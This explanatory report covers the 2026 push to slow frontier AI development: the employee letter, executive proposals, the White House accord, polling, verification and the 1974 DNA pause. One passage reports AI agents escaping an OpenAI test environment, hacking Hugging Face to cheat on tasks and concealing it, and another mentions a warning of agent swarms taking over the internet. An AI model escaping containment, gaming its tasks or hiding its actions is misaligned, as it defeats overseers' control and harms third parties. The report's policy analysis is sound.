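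In the formula for the harm a restriction removes, *r* is small for a moratorium in a single state, and *d*, the share that moves elsewhere, is close to 1. Moratoria across much of the country would have a larger effect, because the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Developers couldn't quickly replace so many sites abroad, where power and construction also take years to arrange. But the slowdown would fall mainly on American companies, and could shrink the lead over China that the chip controls are meant to protect.

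Local support should also keep a moratorium in place while the complaint lasts, because the people who benefit live nearby and vote, and the companies that lose can often build elsewhere. But the support depends on problems that developers can fix. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and to use less water. If other developers make similar promises and keep them, many residents will have no reason left to object, even if they also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

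## Calls to slow or pause AI development in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No pause followed, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

The 2026 campaign has asked for less and has had much more powerful supporters, many of whom run or work for the companies that would have to slow down. They usually talk about "pacing" AI, which means slowing improvement in the best models without stopping it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes this preference to fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build any technology that can be built, so an indefinite pause isn't practical, but a delay might leave enough time to develop safeguards.

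### The July letter

In July, people learned that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The agents hacked the site to cheat on tasks OpenAI had set them, and concealed what they were doing.

About a week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later if needed, but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

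Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their employees. The letter is good evidence of concern among senior researchers, who were more likely to sign, but it doesn't show what most employees think, because most didn't sign. Some of them may have disagreed with the letter, and others may never have seen it.

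The modest request probably helped to attract signatures, but it also drew criticism from people who wanted more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter played down the danger. Other critics feared that any international system for controlling AI could become tyrannical. thezvi replies to them that preparation takes time, and that a government that starts only when it urgently needs a slowdown will have worse ways of imposing one.

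### What Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted

In early September a safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay saying that within 6 to 12 months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, and Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, describe Amodei's main requests:

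- Leading companies should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops.
- The US government should waive antitrust law so that competing companies can coordinate on safety.
- Democratic governments should help the companies coordinate.
- The United States and China should agree on a "speed limit" for AI development, and at the very least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

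The antitrust waiver matters because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking American law, even if their reason is safety.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised similar access for evaluators. But he didn't think companies had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be because safety checks take time and money. His proposal is weaker than a speed limit agreed between governments.

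Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also supported the call. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the risks overblown.

#### Why one company won't slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Martin compare the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Some invented scores show how it works. Each is for the company making the choice, and higher is better.

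| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

A company scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change the scores, but a penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice.

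The problem is easier if racing alone is so dangerous that it scores only 2.5. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it were sure its rival was doing the same, so reliable inspections might be enough, without any penalty.

Investors may push Amodei and Altman towards a harder position than the one they talk as if they are in. When Amodei published the essay, both of their companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell that week. However, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which suggests the company was willing to accept some cost.

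### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, saying that America led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he called the warnings "a hoax". Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI had risks but was suspicious that companies were begging for regulation, which he said felt like "a Trojan horse".

David Sacks, formerly Trump's main adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, which implies that they don't need an antitrust waiver. He added that the companies were partly trying to protect themselves from lawsuits, since they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

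Sacks is right that a company can delay its own model. OpenAI did so on 28 September, when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But a delay at one company doesn't stop its competitors, and the waiver was meant to let the companies act together. They may well be worried about lawsuits too, but that doesn't make the danger less real.

China's government was also unenthusiastic. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance. Forlini reports that people in China saw the proposed slowdown as another attempt to preserve America's lead, like the limits on chip exports. Amodei had given them some reason to think so by comparing the competition with the Cold War and repeating that America should not sell China advanced chips. China would have had to accept a limit on the pace of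 AI development while its companies remained short of computing power.

Trump feared that slowing AI development would help China, while critics in China thought it would help America. They seem to have had different slowdowns in mind. If only America slows down, China can catch up, but if both slow down equally, America stays ahead.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel may help them deal with an accident, but it does not limit what either country develops.

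### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Its official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and to stop the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to hire independent auditors and set up a committee of board members to review the results. Trump wanted a board of about 10 people to oversee the arrangement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

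None of these steps requires a company to slow down, even if an auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later.

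The accord had no deadlines until the companies met Trump's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
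| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies do have deadlines, which should at least make it easier to see whether they have done what they promised. Even if every company meets its deadlines, models could keep improving as quickly as before.

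### What the polls found

Several surveys in September asked Americans about the pace of AI. The largest came from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll that covered the speed of AI development. It was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, an advocate of AI regulation who had run for Congress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers whether people wanted to slow or stop AI development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI.

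| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bores's organisation, September | 1,502 registered voters | The speed of AI | Half said too fast |
| CBS News, September | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
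| Sanders–Casar bill, reported 10 September | US voters | A bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |

The 14-point gap between the first two results doesn't show that opinion changed during September. One survey covered all adults and the other only registered voters, and the wording may have differed too.

The 68% support for a bill to pause AI is surprising, because most people in the CBS poll did not want to stop AI. Some people may think of a pause as a short delay, or may support a bill because they like its general aim. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of voters would accept a complete halt.

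### Whether public support would last

The main evidence that support is broad comes from the AP-NORC poll, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, so voters have not yet divided over AI along party lines as they have over many other issues. A July survey also found bipartisan support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*).

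Support may be shallow because AI matters little to most voters. It came last among 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation, so a politician who ignores it may lose few votes. People might also change their minds once a restriction affected them. Support for a TikTok ban fell as the ban came closer.

A pause on development would leave people the AI tools they already use, so it should provoke much less reactance than taking away an app or a favourite chatbot. Young people's opinions also suggest that using AI does not make people oppose a slowdown. AP-NORC has found that young adults use AI the most, yet Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

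#### What people would give up

The question of whether AI is moving too fast leaves out the downsides of slowing it down. A survey experiment could describe the same slowdown to several randomly assigned groups and tell each group about a different downside, such as lost jobs, the loss of a useful service or a Chinese lead in AI. Comparing support across the groups would show how much each downside mattered.

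AP-NORC's questions about priorities give only indirect evidence. Most adults rated growing the economy as very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The prospect of a weaker economy might therefore reduce support more than the prospect of a Chinese lead. But people can rate several aims as important without saying which they would sacrifice, and a Chinese lead might seem more worrying if it happened.

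Support for a pause in 2023 varied with how the question was asked. YouGov, a polling company, used different wordings and found 58–61% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research group, offered a neutral answer and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. This comparison covers the effect of wording, not cost, but it shows that some support is weak enough to disappear when people can easily avoid taking sides.

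Polling on climate policy shows more clearly how cost can reduce support. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, a little over half of Americans said they would pay a monthly fee of $1 on their electricity bills to combat climate change, but fewer than three in ten would pay $10. Support for slowing AI could fall in a similar way, though people may not react to a missed pay rise or a smaller pension as they do to a fee on a bill.

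A pause could have a large economic cost. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027. If a pause halved that, spending would fall by 1.25% of output. The loss to the American economy would be smaller because many chips come from abroad. A mild slowdown might not reduce construction, since companies also need data centres to run existing models. Still, investors and construction firms would notice a halt long before most chatbot users did, so they would probably start the backlash.

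Many Americans in both parties want AI to develop more slowly, and a government could probably begin a slowdown without large protests. It is much less clear that voters would keep supporting one for several years if stock prices fell or China caught up.

### How companies and governments could evade a pause

A company could move its work to a country that had not joined the pause, just as a developer can avoid a state's data centre moratorium by building elsewhere. An American rule could still apply to American companies and chips abroad. Because a large data centre takes years to build, relocation would threaten a long pause more than a short one.

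Secret work would be harder to detect. People outside a data centre can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could also let military projects continue and hide them from foreign inspectors.

Companies can also improve AI without larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If governments limited the size of training runs and left the limit unchanged for two years, three such halvings would make the same computing power go eight times as far, so a company could make considerable progress without breaking the rule. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, some of which requires relatively few chips.

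A rival government might never join the pause, or leave it early. If America stopped for a year and China kept going at its current speed, China would go from roughly three to nine months behind to roughly three to nine months ahead. China might slow down, since its companies rely partly on American chips and models, but few American politicians would want to depend on that.

Researchers and companies have proposed various ways of checking whether others are keeping to a pause, and each leaves something out:

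| Check | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and data centre inspections | Who has enough computing power for a large training run | Smuggled chips, or work spread over many small sites |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Where large data centres are operating | Training and ordinary use can look similar |
| Evaluators working inside companies | What a company is training and how it tests it | Companies and governments that refuse access |
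| Protection for employees who report violations | Secret projects | Countries where reporting one is a crime |

Together, these checks could make it hard for a large American company to break a pause secretly. They would work much less well against a government willing to hide a project and punish anyone who revealed it.

### The DNA research pause of 1974–75

Scientists have kept to a voluntary pause before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that might cause cancer, into DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

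The pause lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, the laboratories it targeted kept to it. In February 1975, around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology research, made following the rules a condition of its funding.

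In both the pause and the 2026 campaign, leading researchers, some of whom were competing with one another, asked for limits on their own work before anyone had shown that it caused harm.

But their pause was much easier to keep. It covered two kinds of experiment, and most other research continued. Relatively few laboratories could do the work. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, whereas AI companies can profit from a model without publishing how they made it. Little money was at stake either, since the field's first major company, Genentech, was not founded until 1976.

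Competition soon put pressure on the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA.

More seriously, the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme, which went on to develop antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Scientists who published their work observed the pause, but it did nothing to stop the Soviet programme.

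The DNA pause is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop a specific activity for a few months while they agree on safety rules. It is much weaker evidence about a long slowdown across a rich industry. A closer AI equivalent would be a short halt to one risky practice, such as letting AI systems improve their successors without close human supervision, with a set date for agreeing on the rules that would replace the halt.

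### Who could order a company to stop

The US government has already stopped the release of AI models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 it used export control law to ban Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials feared people could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. The ban lasted a couple of weeks according to Garekar, and several weeks according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

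The government can therefore act quickly and without first proving its case in public. But keeping a model from users is different from stopping a company from developing the next one. Another order Trump signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

Bills in Congress would set different standards of proof. Sanders and Casar propose a pause that Congress itself would order. To enforce a ban of this kind, the government would normally have to show only that a company had done the prohibited work, not that a particular model was dangerous. The difficulty would be defining superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know when it was about to break the law.

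Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took another approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would bar a company from releasing an advanced model unless the company took part in an Energy Department testing programme and provided the requested information. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The government would not have to prove that a model would cause harm before acting against a company that refused to cooperate.

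Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

A court would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a danger that nobody has seen before. Amodei's warning in September was about something that might happen in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could reasonably decide that this was not imminent.

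None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that consensus was "elusive". For now, the government's main tool for stopping a model is export control law, and its use depends on a president who does not want to slow AI down.
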